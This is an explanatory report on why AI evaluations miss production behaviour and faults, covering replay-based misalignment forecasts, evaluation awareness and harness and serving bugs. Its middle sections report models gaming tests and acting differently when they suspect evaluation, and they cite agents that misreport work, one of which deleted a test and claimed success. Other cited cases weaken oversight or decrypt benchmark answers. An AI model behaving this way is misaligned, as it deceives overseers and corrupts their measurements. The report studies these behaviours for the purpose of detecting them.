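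OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure problems that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Replaying coding sessions with simulated tools

A reply in ChatGPT may need no tools, but Codex may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers a developer. Those calls depend on files, running programs and outside services that may have changed since the recording. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous because it could leak data or damage something, which are the behaviors the test is supposed to predict.

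Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model supply the tool results. They used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and a separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. They used only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, so the sample may not represent all internal use.

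The first of the simulator's four aids was the original trajectory. If GPT-5.5 runs a command that GPT-5.4 also ran, the simulator can return the recorded result, including a timeout or a lost connection. Reproducing these failures is useful because agents often misbehave when something fails unexpectedly. The trajectory helps less when GPT-5.5 takes a very different approach, because the recording may not contain a similar command.

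The second was a container with the codebase as it stood at the time, including files the developer had not yet added to version control. The simulator can run a command there, such as a code search or a test, and return the real output, as long as the command doesn't need the network or anything else outside the container.

For other commands, the simulator could search a database of results from other sessions to find, for example, what an internal deployment tool normally prints. It also had read-only access to network services such as an issue tracker, where it could read the current contents but not post a comment or close an issue.

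To test realism, Williams and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested on its own improved realism, and the benefits seemed to add up.

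### What the realism test does not show

A simulated tool result can look real but be wrong. Suppose the candidate changes the code that charges customers and then runs a test that contacts an outside payment service. The simulator cannot make the payment, so it writes a log in the usual format that shows all 12 tests passing. If the change contains a bug, the real test would have failed and the candidate would probably have kept working. Instead, it reports success. Nothing in the log reveals the error to the judge, because working agents produce the same kind of log.

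Williams and colleagues did not measure whether the replayed sessions ended with working code. A replay could estimate well how often an agent lies about its tools and still give the wrong pass rate. The aids make this error less likely for work that stays inside the codebase, where the agent can receive real output. The risk is greatest when the candidate solves a problem in a new way that relies on outside services, and a better model may do this more often.

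The 49.5% also depends on the judge. It shares a base model with the simulator, so it may miss the simulator's typical mistakes. OpenAI also improved both prompts over eight rounds, which could have tuned the simulator's output to get past this judge. The judge did identify the real continuation 88% of the time when the simulator had no aids. But the real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so a very good judge might have distinguished them by differences between the two models, even if the tools had been simulated perfectly.

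Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions provides better evidence about behavior. OpenAI says the simulated rates of misalignment were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. Accuracy could be compared the same way, by running each project's tests on the original and the replayed code.

The simulation predicted more misalignment for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not compare that prediction with what GPT-5.5 did after release, so the coding forecasts, unlike the ChatGPT ones, have not been checked against production.

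### Can models recognise a test?

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and recorded conversations contain fewer clues of a test than prepared tasks do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete trajectories and classify each as real use or an evaluation. Separately, a monitor checked for *metagaming*, reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

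| Source of the trajectory | Classified as an evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated ChatGPT traffic | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| SWE-bench | 100.00% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench, OpenAI's private coding test | 99.51% | 16.91% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| Tests that tempt the model to cheat | 100.00% | 76.03% |

The classifier can evidently recognize a benchmark even when it has been kept private. It relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

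The real traffic in the table comes from ChatGPT, so the comparison with SWE-bench mixes the difference between tests and real use with the difference between coding and ordinary chat. Real coding sessions might have a higher rate than 5%. The classifier also had to give an answer, whereas an agent at work may never consider the question. The model never explicitly said in the SWE-bench trajectories that it thought someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The monitor rated metagaming's average influence on the model's decisions at about 9 out of 100 in SWE-bench and 73 in the tests that tempt the model to cheat.

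Newer models seem to suspect very often that they are in alignment tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was being tested, and the figure does not show how often the suspicion changed what it did.

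Anthropic's measure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to that. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state looked for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Such cases appeared in 43% of the transcripts in Anthropic's automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

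### Does recognition change the result?

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar production situations, where an agent on a long task comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better in tests because they know someone is watching. Some did much worse in the tests, especially those that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was for.

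Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Stating the test's true purpose raised the success rate substantially, and stating a false purpose lowered it. An agent that finds a locked file might try to get around the lock because it thinks the test measures persistence, when it really measures whether the agent respects restrictions.

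A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems to conflict with this. In a coding environment designed to tempt the agent to cheat, adding one line to the start of the prompt cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. However, the line described the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", so it revealed the test and also hinted at its purpose. The result may therefore fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, with Fable 5.2 better at picking up the hint. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

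Recognising that it is being tested can also raise a model's accuracy score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Coding agents that look up published fixes get a similar advantage, though they may not realise they are being tested.

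### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's forecasts because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three GPT-5 models. The rates predicted from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates predicted from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

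Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misleading actions from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

WildChat is much less useful for predicting how agents will behave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and separately examined six kinds of misbehavior that they associate with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for these six as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The comparison used ChatGPT traffic, which has far fewer agent sessions than Codex, so the predictions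 could be worse for a real coding product.

A public collection of coding sessions might work better. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 5,000 sessions from one such collection, SWE-chat, and about 3,600 from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. It looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission, or exaggerated their success. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it could not convert.

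In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of weakened oversight and 1.8% a severe case of exaggerated success. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two groups of developers may have used different models and given them different work, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, the gap suggests that a forecast based on one group of developers could be wrong by a factor of ten or more for another.

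Zhang graded what the agents had already done and did not replay the sessions with a new model.

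## Why have evaluations missed faults that users noticed?

Developers sometimes complain that a coding agent has become worse while its maker's evaluations still look normal. In 2025 and again in 2026, Anthropic traced such complaints to real faults and explained why its tests had missed them. Complaints can also be mistaken, because even an unchanged agent fails more often on some days than on others.

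### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into reports that Claude Code had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, attributes them to three changes in the product around the model. The API was unaffected, so a benchmark that called the models directly would have missed these faults.

| Change | Time in the product | Models | Anthropic's tests before release |
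|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort as the default, instead of high | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly lower quality, much lower latency |
| Removal of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No fault found |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No loss of quality found |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but erratic decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish users' reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems.

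Users' own records contained signs of a change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

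### A trade-off that users rejected

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers or acts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen and their usage limits ran out.

In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable on most tasks but much faster, and it avoided very long waits. Anthropic made it the default and explained why in a message in the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, Anthropic restored high effort as the default, and it later set an even higher default for Opus 4.7.

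The tests correctly detected a loss of quality, but they could not show whether developers would accept it in return for faster answers. Anthropic wrongly guessed that they would. The average may also have hidden a larger loss on difficult tasks, where extra thinking probably helps most, but Anthropic published no figures.

An outside benchmark could easily have missed this change. Evaluators often choose the effort setting themselves, so a test of Opus 4.6 at high effort would have given the same result in March as in February, even though most users were at medium effort by then.

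### The bug in old sessions

The second change contained a bug that the tests never triggered. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for its edits and tool calls remain available to it. Resuming a session after a long pause uses more of a user's limit because it misses the cache. InfoQ quotes an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns to a session with 900,000 tokens and the first new message consumes a significant part of that user's limit.

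To make this cheaper, Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to do this once and then go back to sending the full reasoning history. Instead, it removed old reasoning on every turn until the session ended.

Suppose a developer returns from lunch to a session with 30 blocks of reasoning. The first request keeps only the newest block, as Anthropic intended. The model then works out why a test fails and edits a file. A turn or two later, the history still contains the edit but not the reasoning behind it. If the developer sends a message while a tool is running, that starts another turn, and the model loses even the reasoning from the work in progress. Users noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

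The repeated removals also changed the prompt, so later requests missed the cache. This made sessions more expensive, although the change was meant to reduce their cost. Anthropic believes the cache misses caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

The code containing the bug passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' everyday use. A typical benchmark attempt starts a new conversation and runs without a break, so it would not trigger the bug however many tasks the benchmark had. To catch it reliably, a test had to wait an hour and then continue for several turns. A single message after the wait could have missed the bug because the first removal was correct.

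Anthropic calls this a corner case, but some developers routinely worked this way. In the blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) mentions having 11 such sessions open after recently closing dozens more. Willison estimates spending more time prompting in these sessions than in recently started ones. This is one heavy user's estimate, and Anthropic has not published the share of work done in resumed sessions.

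Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages for internal users only, so employees were using a slightly different system from customers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic doesn't explain how either experiment interfered with the bug, or how many customers the display change protected. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

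Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but it covers one bug that Anthropic already knew about, and there is no count of false alarms on harmless changes.

### The word limits

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. Before releasing the model, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no loss of quality, and released it to users on April 16.

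During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Unlike the bug in old sessions, the word limits were active in every test of the new prompt, but the original evaluations did not detect the harm. Those evaluations may have used the wrong kinds of task, or too few attempts to distinguish a small drop from chance.

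The 3% figure is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give a margin of error or say whether the drop is in percentage points. Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by chance, although the similar result for two models makes this one more believable. Anthropic didn't need strong proof, since removing the instruction had little downside. It also doesn't explain why the instruction would cause a drop. Perhaps the model uses its notes between tool calls to keep track of the work, so shorter notes leave it with less information.

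InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that brevity instructions stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the word limits Anthropic described, so both accounts could be true. InfoQ treats the success of the user's workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis but reports no measurements of that success.

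Some harness developers don't appear to run this kind of evaluation. Ben Sghaier and colleagues inspected the public test system of Qwen Code, whose releases varied in quality. It had more than 300 tests of whether the software worked correctly, but none that ran the agent on a coding benchmark or limited its token use. A release could therefore pass every test and still make the agent worse. The researchers consider this one plausible reason that such releases reached users.

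### Serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's earlier incident involved the servers that run its models. For 56.5 hours, some Opus 4.1 requests received worse answers, including malformed responses and problems with tool calls in Claude Code, according to an early notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* later described three overlapping faults.

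The first began on August 5, when some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming million-token context window. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 but does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

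The second fault came from a configuration error on August 25, which caused the servers to occasionally assign a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, and it affected the step that chooses each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server normally picks at random from the most probable ones. Anthropic's models run across many chips, so the server has to compare results from all of them to find the most probable tokens. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the least probable tokens.

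Because of the compiler bug, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. If a closing bracket had a 97% probability, for example, the server might have to choose from the tokens that shared the other 3%.

An old workaround had been hiding the bug in the approximate method. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero. Part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and part used 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, engineers fixed this precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug.

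The fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. It could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it, or on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but it withdrew the new code from that model as a precaution.

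### Sticky routing and recovery from errors

The misrouting affected some developers far more than others because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". Once a server had answered a request, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go to the same server.

Consider sessions of 100 requests each, with 0.8% of all requests misrouted. If misrouting struck each request independently, the share of sessions with at least one bad request would be

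$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$$

or 55%, but most of those sessions would have only one or two. With completely sticky routing, only 0.8% of sessions would have any bad requests, but in those sessions all 100 would be bad. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes. A few developers could therefore have a very poor session while their colleagues noticed nothing.

This kind of fault barely changes an average. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, sticky misrouting at a rate of 0.8% would affect about four tasks. Even if it made the agent fail all four, the pass rate would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, less than the usual variation between two runs. The overall pass rate would have fallen by 1.6 points in the worst hour if misrouting had cut an affected task's chance of success by 10 points.

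Anthropic also says that its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a bad token might put a stray Thai character in a Python file. The tests then fail with a syntax error, and the agent reads the error, deletes the character and passes the tests. A grader that checks only the final files records a success, but a developer using the agent sees the strange character and has to wait for the extra steps.

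Recovery would help less in a session that stayed on the wrong server, since that server would also handle any repairs. Recovery could therefore explain why evaluations missed errors scattered across many sessions, and averaging could explain why they missed severe problems in a few.

Anthropic normally releases changes to a small group first, but that did not catch these faults either. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine server change. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

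### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

In autumn 2025, around the time it launched the model GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI received a growing number of complaints about Codex. Neither employees' use nor the main product metrics pointed to a problem. OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to look for one full-time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that they had found several small faults rather than a single large one.

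One fault was in the hardware. The team ran evaluations on each type of machine and found slightly worse performance on some older ones, which an evaluation on newer hardware alone would have missed. It also trained models to predict how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on details such as the hardware, client version and time of day. These gave some support to the finding, and OpenAI removed the old machines.

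Another bug, in the software that restricts which tokens the model can produce, could make an answer switch languages mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so an evaluation with 200 attempts would have about a 61% chance of never encountering it.

Users' habits had also changed. More sessions were long enough to need compaction, and OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each additional compaction in a session. Codex could therefore seem worse to its users even if OpenAI had changed nothing, while its score on a benchmark of short, fresh tasks would have stayed the same. OpenAI improved how Codex handles repeated summaries and advised users to start new conversations more often.

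The team also ruled out several possible causes. It found no loss of quality from two months of prompt changes or from web search. It compared the exact tokens that different versions of the API had sent to the model and found two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, but these had no effect on performance.

But the investigation missed at least one real fault. johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a security measure that OpenAI included in the released version of Codex from October 1. Before the main program started, the measure deleted the settings that tell other programs where to find shared libraries, the code they depend on. Developers with unusual installations could see the correct settings in their own terminal, but the commands Codex ran didn't have them.

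Those commands often still worked, but much more slowly, because they fell back on ordinary libraries or used the processor instead of the graphics card. A matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. johnzfitch reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some graphics-card work, though these varied between systems. The agent could then reach a time limit while running correct code.

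OpenAI had run evaluations on every client version since 0.40, including releases with the fault, which first appeared in 0.43. But those evaluations would not have revealed the fault if the test machines had their libraries in the standard place. An outside developer, johnzfitch, reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more than three months after the faulty release, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. This is the developer's own account, but OpenAI thanked johnzfitch in its release notes.

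### A fault that needed heavy traffic

Zhipu AI's servers handle hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day. According to the news article *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users of its GLM-5 models reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex tasks. Engineers could not reproduce these problems in a normal test environment. They succeeded only after imitating the production setup and raising the load, which produced 3 to 5 faulty responses in 10,000.

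The main cause was a memory conflict between two groups of machines, one that processed the prompt and one that generated the answer. If a request ended early, the second group could reuse a piece of memory before the first had finished writing to it, so one conversation's data could end up in another's. This rarely happens on a server with little traffic, so an offline evaluation that sends a few requests at a time would probably never have revealed the problem.

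Zhipu then had the machines that generate answers wait for a confirmation before reusing the memory. According to the article, the anomaly rate fell from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. The article does not explain why the first figure is far lower than the rate in the load test, but the test's deliberately heavy load may be the reason.

Zhipu also found that it could use *speculative decoding* to detect bad output during generation. In speculative decoding, a fast method proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The model accepted unusually few proposals when the text was garbled and almost all of them when it was repetitive. The servers now stop a response when the acceptance rate is outside the normal range.

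### The same weights at different hosts

Companies that offer open-weight models can also introduce faults of their own. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, received many complaints about Kimi K2's tool calls and began testing the companies that host it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. One measure is the share of tool calls whose arguments match the tool's definition. These are some of the error rates from November 15, 2025, as the share of calls that did not match:

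| Host or serving software | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fireworks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SiliconFlow | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepInfra | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Chutes | 3.3% | 17.0% |
| vLLM | 24.0% | 12.8% |
| SGLang | 26.9% | 4.5% |
| Together | 28.0% | 15.4% |

A host that does well with one model may do badly with another. DeepInfra made no errors with Kimi K2 0905 but got about one call in eight wrong with Kimi K2 Thinking.

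Valid arguments are not enough, because a model may also call tools too rarely or too often. Moonshot therefore checks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does through the official API. It combines precision $P$ (the share of the host's calls that the official API also made) and recall $R$ (the share of the official API's calls that the host also made) in the score

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

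The model's choices are partly random, so even repeated runs of the official API agree only about 84% of the time on this measure. Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. With Kimi K2 0905, Groq's calls were all valid, but it scored 69.5%. Nebius scored 50.6% and made only 644 calls, about half as many as the official API.

An invalid call doesn't always make a task fail, since an agent can usually read the error and try again. Moonshot also sells access to its own models, and its test uses its own API's output as the reference. The API's perfect record is partly due to a safeguard that prevents the model from calling tools that the request did not include. Errors on other hosts therefore don't prove that those hosts had damaged or compressed the weights.

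vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how ordinary software faults can produce such errors. In a first test of Kimi K2 on vLLM, only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with almost 1,300 on Moonshot's API. There were three causes:

- vLLM dropped a setting that marks where the model's reply should begin, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
- vLLM turned an empty message into a list, and the code for that list appeared in the prompt.
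- vLLM discarded some usable calls because their identifiers had an unexpected format. Moonshot's API avoids this by correcting old identifiers before the model sees them.

After the fixes, about 1,000 calls succeeded, and the model used tools at nearly the same points as it did on the official API. But 24% of its calls were still invalid, including some to unavailable tools. Both before and after the fixes, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed, so a monitor that counted only failed requests would have shown no difference.

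Similar faults affect tasks without tools. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared several programs running the same models. It reports that a small DeepSeek model scored 78.47% with a reference program and 61.87% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Hidden changes to the prompt or to token selection can explain such gaps. For instance, Ollama added an extra token at the start of the prompt even when the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Models that do not use that token were unaffected.

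Commercial hosts of the same model also differ. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Their scores were up to 9.5 points apart on a mathematics test and 4.8 points apart on a combined measure of quality, and the slowest responses took 2.9 times as long on one service as on another. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts also differ in how much context they accept and how they report errors. Either difference could stop an agent on a long task. The paper did not measure the quality of answers.

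### Did the remedies work?

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic replaced the approximate method for choosing tokens with an exact one and added a check for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working server from a broken one, and promised to run evaluations continuously on production systems. When users complained again in 2026, it could immediately confirm that its API and servers were not to blame. Better checks may have helped, though Anthropic gives no details. These checks did not cover the harness, where the new faults were, and the evaluations again missed a loss of quality that mattered.

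In 2026, Anthropic promised that more employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to do further line-by-line tests. Changes that might lower quality will get trial periods and reach users gradually.

The broader evaluations would probably have caught the harm from the word limits, since one of them later did. A gradual release might have revealed sooner that users disliked medium effort. It is less certain that these measures would have caught the bug in old sessions. Moving employees to the public version would have taken them out of the queuing experiment, but the display change hid the bug in that version too. Anthropic improved its code reviewer but did not announce a test that resumes a session after leaving it idle.

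OpenAI had moved all its employees to the public setup in October 2025. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off for particular users, and planned to remove 80 more. A new feedback command, which Tibo considers particularly valuable, let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Still, the library fault remained in Codex for more than two months after employees had switched, presumably because few of them had an installation that triggered it.

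Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* announced a larger set of tests with the release of Kimi K2.6. Moonshot had found that many unexpected benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings, so its API now enforces the correct ones in thinking mode. The new tests check those settings first and then cover images, long answers, tool calls and full coding tasks. They take about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do. The announcement includes scores only for Moonshot's own API, so it does not yet show that other hosts have improved.

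## How can a team detect a gap between evaluation and production?

User complaints revealed most of these faults. A team can also look for them itself, and the easiest checks need no benchmark. These checks are worth doing first because they often show the cause of a gap, whereas a difference in pass rates shows only that a gap exists.

| Check | Rough cost | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
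| Compare the requests sent by the test and the product | Hours | A wrong prompt, tool definition, setting, history or endpoint | Faults in how servers and tools handle identical requests |
| Send the same tool calls to both | A day or two | Missing programs, different limits, errors and delays | Changes in how the model uses the tools |
| Run the same model on the same tasks through both | Hundreds or thousands of attempts | The combined effect on accuracy, cost and latency | Small gaps, and conditions absent from the tasks |
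| Test the live product continuously and release changes gradually | Permanent | Later changes, and faults that need real traffic | Slight losses of quality, and often the cause |

### Comparing requests

The team first needs a record of the agent's whole configuration. tianpan.co's *Eval-Prod Drift* lists seven parts of an agent that companies often update separately, including the system prompt, model version, tool definitions and feature flags. In one example, someone corrects the live prompt during an incident, but the evaluation keeps loading the old prompt from the code repository.

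The post recommends computing a *hash*, a short code that changes if the text changes, from all seven parts and logging it with every request. The team can then check whether it has ever evaluated the configuration that most users receive. The recommendation is one practitioner's opinion and has no data behind it, but the method takes little work.

Hashing each fixed part of the prompt separately is more useful than hashing the finished prompt, which may contain the date, the current folder or a code that changes with every request. Separate hashes also show which part changed.

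A recorded setting may have no effect. For example, the Qwen models' server ignored the reasoning effort setting. Liu and Han confirmed this with a test prompt and by checking that the models did about as much reasoning per step as in OpenCode, which didn't send the setting. A setting's value can also be misleading, as when Claude Code compacted its context at about 78,000 tokens because its window was set to 110,000.

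The team should then capture the complete requests that the test and the released product send for the same task. Comparing the first requests shows differences in the prompt, tools, settings and endpoint. Differences in how the harness handles history may appear only in later requests, such as those at step 20, after compaction or in a resumed session.

Identical requests can reach the model as different text because the server converts the messages and tool definitions into a single prompt. When Kimi K2's tool calls failed, vLLM's investigator built the prompt outside the server and sent the finished text to a simpler endpoint. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in the server's conversion. For harder cases, the investigator recommends comparing the final token sequences.

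Tibo's team did this for Codex and also reviewed more than 100 code changes to the API. Customers of a closed model usually can't see the tokens, but they can compare the input counts on their bills. If the same request counts as 12,000 tokens through one route and 12,300 through another, something has probably added text.

### Sending identical tool calls

In the next check, a script sends a fixed list of tool calls to both systems, starting from identical copies of a project. The list should include ordinary searches, edits and test runs, plus a command that fails, one that hangs, one that needs the network and one that prints a very long result. For example, mini-SWE-agent keeps only the beginning and end of a result longer than 10,000 characters, so commands with short results would not trigger this truncation.

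The team compares the text returned to the model, the error codes, the changed files and the time taken. It should ignore expected differences, such as timestamps and temporary folder names, and repeat each call several times because timings vary.

According to Fitch, the developer known online as johnzfitch, the library fault in Codex produced no obvious error message, but a call listing the environment variables could have exposed it. The fault affected only release builds on certain machines, so a team has to test the released program on several kinds of machine, and measure speed as well as success, to catch similar problems.

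Scripted calls don't show whether the model will use a tool correctly. In another example from tianpan.co, a calendar service renames a parameter from "attendee_emails" to "invitees", but the model keeps using the old name. A script that uses the new name would succeed every time.

### Running the same model through both systems

In a *parity test*, the team runs the same model version on the same tasks through both the evaluation system and the released product. It should alternate between the two over the same hours so that changes in server load affect both. It should also rerun each system to measure how much results vary between runs, because only a difference larger than that variation is evidence of a gap. OpenAI similarly replayed a model's own conversations to separate environment errors from changes in what users asked.

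If $b$ of $n$ tasks pass only in the evaluation and $c$ only in production, the flip rate is again $f = (b+c)/n$ and the gap is $(b-c)/n$. If the systems are equally good, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so $b-c$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$, or $\sqrt{fn}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the standard error of the gap:

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

A difference counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, because chance makes the measured gap too small as often as too large. To detect a gap four times in five, the true gap $d$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

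$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}, \qquad n \approx \frac{7.84\,f}{d^2}$$

The median flip rate for reruns on Liu and Han's hard tasks is 13%. At that rate, a team can detect a gap of about 4.8 points with 445 tasks. It needs about 1,130 tasks to detect a 3-point drop and about 2,550 to detect a 2-point drop.

These figures are slightly optimistic. Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 5.2 points for 447 tasks with a flip rate of 14%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which flipped only about 7% of tasks, they could detect a difference of 3.7 points on their larger set. A team should therefore measure its own agent's flip rate before deciding how many tasks it needs.

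The approximation fails for very small tests. With 45 tasks and a 13% flip rate, a team can expect about six flips. Even if all six go the same way, the exact two-sided p-value is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

and five flips in one direction would give 0.06, which is not significant. Liu and Han calculate that at a 14% flip rate, no test with fewer than 55 tasks can detect a gap of any size four times in five.

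Cost and latency need their own comparison, because they can change while the pass rate stays the same. When Tibo's team evaluated successive Codex releases, version 0.45 performed as well as earlier ones but used about 10% fewer tokens.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs reduce the random variation in each task's result. If the team runs every task $k$ times in each system, it can replace $n$ with $nk$ in the formula. With three runs of 445 tasks, the team can detect a gap of about 2.8 points, instead of 4.8 with a single run.

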